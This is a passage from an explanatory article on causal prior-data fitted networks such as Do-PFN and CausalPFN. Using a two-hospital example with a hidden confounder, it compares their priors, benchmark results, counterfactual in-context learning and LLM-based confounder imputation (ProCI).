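When the data cannot identify an effect, the estimate should remain uncertain no matter how many records there are. If half the simulated worlds are like the first hospital, the estimate should give +0.10 and −0.14 equal probability.

A more varied simulator would spread the probability over a wider range of effects. Suppose the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the drug is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and likewise the share of treated patients who would have recovered without it. Even with unlimited records, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that the drug helps on average, and a 90 per cent interval for its effect would run from −0.41 to +0.27.

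Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal diagram, including one with a hidden confounder that makes the effect unidentifiable. In that case its predictions were very uncertain, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. Where the effect was identifiable, the intervals were slightly too wide. Do-PFN also predicted outcomes more accurately than ordinary regression models, even with the hidden confounder. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the confounder leaves subtle traces in the data that narrow down the possibilities, but the hospital's two yes-or-no columns contain no such traces.

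These results support the theory, but the test worlds came from the same family of mechanisms as the training worlds. They show that the network learned its prior well, but not that the prior suits real hospitals.

Do-PFN's output is also limited in what it can express. It predicts a patient's outcome, and for recovery that prediction is a single probability. An output of 0.64 could reflect confidence that 64 per cent of patients would recover, or doubt about whether the figure is 58 or 70. For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, doubt about the causal model widens the prediction, but so does ordinary variation between patients, and the output does not separate the two. Do-PFN's results with the hidden confounder contradict a stronger claim in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026), that all existing causal PFNs give only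 a point estimate and cannot flag unidentifiable effects.

### A prior without hidden causes

In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite kind of prior. They start with a real or synthetic table and use some columns as each individual's recorded characteristics and two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of those characteristics then sets the probability of treatment, so no hidden confounder can exist. The network learns to predict the expected outcome under each treatment and outputs a distribution over possible values of that expectation.

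This target could represent uncertainty between 58 and 70 per cent, but the prior rules that uncertainty out. Given the first hospital's two columns, an ideally trained CausalPFN would estimate that the drug lowers recovery by 14 points, and its interval would narrow around that wrong answer as more records were added.

Balazadeh and colleagues justify the restriction with a proof that, under mild conditions, the network's ideal estimates converge on the truth if and only if the observational data identify the expected outcomes in almost every world the prior can produce. There is no such guarantee with a broad prior such as Do-PFN's. They also acknowledge that CausalPFN's estimates may be invalid when a confounder is hidden. Someone who knows how the hospital assigns treatment can judge whether to use CausalPFN, but the network's confidence doesn't help with that judgment.

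A prior can also mislead by making the network's intervals far too narrow, as happened when Balazadeh and colleagues trained it on one family of functions and tested it on another. Widening the intervals until they covered enough of the recorded outcomes fixed this in their tests. The same comparison with recorded outcomes would not reveal a problem at the first hospital, because the predictions of 0.58 and 0.72 match those outcomes perfectly.

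*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a "prior-induced confounding bias" that arises when the simulated worlds differ from the real one, and proposes a correction. In their survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell trace this bias to priors in which confounding is usually weak. They add that a simulation study, *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), found signs that CausalPFN's intervals miss the true effect too often, though it is unclear whether that study applied the widening step.

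### Results on benchmarks

Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on 310 data sets with known effects. For effects on individuals with given characteristics, CausalPFN had the best average rank among the methods compared, 2.30. The T-Learner, which fits one prediction model to treated people and another to untreated people, came second at 3.57. For the average effect across everyone, the T-Learner ranked slightly ahead of CausalPFN, with an average rank of 4.31 against 4.45.

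Stith and colleagues repeated part of this comparison and added Do-PFN and CausalFM, a third network of the same type. (Cresswell also co-wrote the CausalPFN paper.) Their data come from a study of how a job-training programme affected earnings, with comparison groups from two American surveys, CPS and PSID. A model fitted to the real data simulated the outcomes, so the true effects are known. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect, so a method that always predicted no effect would score 1.

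| | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| T-Learner | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 seconds |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 | not reported |

The best method overall for estimating the average effect was inverse propensity weighting, a decades-old technique that gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. CausalPFN was much faster than the T-Learner, but nearly all of the T-Learner's time went to two automated searches for good settings, which the researchers had limited to 900 seconds each.

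Do-PFN and CausalFM did little better than predicting no effect. A prior that allows for hidden confounding can shrink estimates toward zero in this way. In the second hospital, which has no hidden cause, a network that gave both hospitals equal weight would estimate −0.02 instead of −0.14, a relative error of 0.86. That might explain Do-PFN's result, but it cannot explain CausalFM's, because Stith and colleagues tested a version of CausalFM trained on worlds without hidden confounders.

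The benchmark also contains no hidden confounding, since the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics. Ordinary adjustment therefore gives the right answer, and a model that predicts outcomes well is already close to estimating the effect correctly. Balazadeh and colleagues tested TabPFN, which had no causal training, and found errors of 0.32 and 0.60 on the same two groups. After they trained it for another 48 hours on their causal prior, the errors fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

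Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, designed a test that varies which variables are hidden. They simulated a world once and gave each method several versions of the data with different columns, so the true effects were the same in every version. One version includes the confounder, another a variable that satisfies the front-door criterion, another an instrument, and another two noisy measurements of the confounder.

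No causal network did best on every version, and the rankings changed considerably from one to the next. Jung and colleagues also combined TabPFN with the appropriate identification formula for each version, which was competitive with the causal networks and beat several of them. An analyst who knows which formula applies may therefore gain little from a network that has to infer it.

They also used data from real randomised trials, but chose an outcome measured before the treatment, such as an unemployed person's earnings before they were offered a bonus for finding work. The treatment could not have changed this outcome, so its true effect was zero. Here too, the best method varied from one trial to another.

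### Adding knowledge, bounds and second outcomes

Several newer networks address the gap between the two kinds of prior. Stith and colleagues describe one by Reuter and colleagues whose estimates improved when it was given partial knowledge of the causal diagram. Another, IV-ICL, uses an instrument and returns a range for the effect instead of a single value. A network by Javurek and colleagues estimates how much hidden confounding of a given strength could change the answer, as Cornfield did for smoking. FoundCause estimates the probability that a hidden variable confounds each pair of recorded variables.

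In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train networks on simulated data to jointly predict the outcomes with and without an intervention. A real patient either takes a drug or does not, so only one outcome can be observed, but a simulator can compute both for the same patient.

This matters for how much the effect varies between patients. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without treatment among similar patients, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, the variance of the individual effects is

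σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, individual effects have a standard deviation of about 14 points when the outcomes are independent and 4.5 when their correlation is 0.9. Networks trained on one outcome at a time treat the two as independent by default. Training on pairs of outcomes improved both the estimates and their stated uncertainty in most of the tests by Danisman and colleagues. But even a randomised trial cannot be used to measure the correlation between the two outcomes, so the estimates still depend partly on which correlations the simulator tends to produce.

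### Counterfactuals from examples in a prompt

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied whether a transformer can work out what would have happened in one particular case. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u, where β is the same throughout the prompt and u is noise that differs from pair to pair. The prompt then points to one of the pairs and gives a new value x′. The network must predict what y would have been with the same noise:

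y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

If β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7, changing x to 5 would have made y equal to 11. β changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

A 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer came close to the lowest possible error. Three older kinds of network also learned the task but needed more examples. Versions of the transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets it look back at earlier items, did not learn the task at all. With eight attention heads in total, spreading them over eight layers worked better than putting them all in one. More varied training data also helped.

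Miller and colleagues proved that the task reduces to transforming observed values whenever the outcome and the input together determine the noise. That condition fails in the hospital example, because knowing that a patient recovered does not reveal the patient's exact noise value. The experiment also made x and u independent, so there was no hidden confounder. If u had tended to rise by 1 for each unit of x, a network that fitted a line to the examples would have estimated a slope of 3 instead of 2 and output 13 instead of 11.

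### Treatments over time

A patient in intensive care may get a new dose every few hours, and each dose depends on test results that earlier doses affected. The analyst must adjust for those results when estimating the effect of the next dose, but adjusting for them in the usual way would remove part of the effect of the earlier doses.

The Causal Transformer (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2022) predicts a patient's future outcomes under a proposed sequence of treatments. Unlike Do-PFN and CausalPFN, it has to be trained on each new data set. It reads the patient's past treatments, outcomes and other measurements, and learns a summary of this history that helps predict the outcome but contains as little information as possible about which treatment the doctor chose next. This is meant to stop the network from relying on differences between patients who got different treatments.

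The method assumes that, at every step, the recorded history includes everything that affects both the next treatment and later outcomes. If a doctor raises the dose because a patient looks worse than the test results suggest, and nobody records this, the network will attribute what follows to the higher dose. CausalLongPFN, a network from 2026, performs the same task but is trained on simulated worlds, so it needs no retraining for new data.

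### Asking a language model for the missing cause

If the records omit a confounder, a language model may be able to guess what it is. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure called ProCI. In its example, a table lists patients' age, scan results, surgery and recovery. The language model suggests economic status as a missing confounder, because richer patients may get surgery sooner and better care afterwards. It then estimates each patient's economic status from the other columns, and ProCI adds these estimates as a new column.

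To check whether this is enough, the language model also fills in the outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment. A statistical test then checks whether the completed outcomes are independent of treatment when the recorded and invented columns are held fixed. If they aren't, the model suggests another confounder. The paper reports better estimates of treatment effects across several data sets and language models.

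The first hospital shows what has to be true for this to work. Suppose a language model fills in severity at random with these probabilities:

| Chance that the patient is a severe case | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 69% | 95% |
| Untreated | 11% | 43% |

These are the true shares in the first hospital, so with many patients, adjusting for the invented column would give the right effect, +0.10, even though severity would be wrong for many individuals. But the second hospital has the same records. If the language model filled in the same column there, adjusting for it would change the estimate from −0.14, which is correct, to +0.10. The invented values add no information about the patients, so the change in the estimate comes entirely from assumptions encoded in the language model about how doctors choose treatments and how severity affects recovery.

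ProCI's check cannot distinguish the two hospitals either, because it tests outcomes that the language model supplied. Suppose the model predicts that 58 per cent of the first hospital's untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, and that 72 per cent of its treated patients would have recovered without it. The completed outcomes would then be independent of treatment, so the data would pass the test even though severity was still missing.

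The paper justifies the check by supposing that the language model's knowledge of the world potentially covers all relevant hidden confounders. Besides naming the confounders, the model would need to estimate roughly how strongly each one affects treatment and outcome in the hospital in question. It might be able to do this for a well-studied disease, but probably not for the habits of one hospital's doctors. A suggested confounder can still be useful even if the model doesn't invent values for it, because the hospital can start recording that variable or look for it in the doctors' notes.
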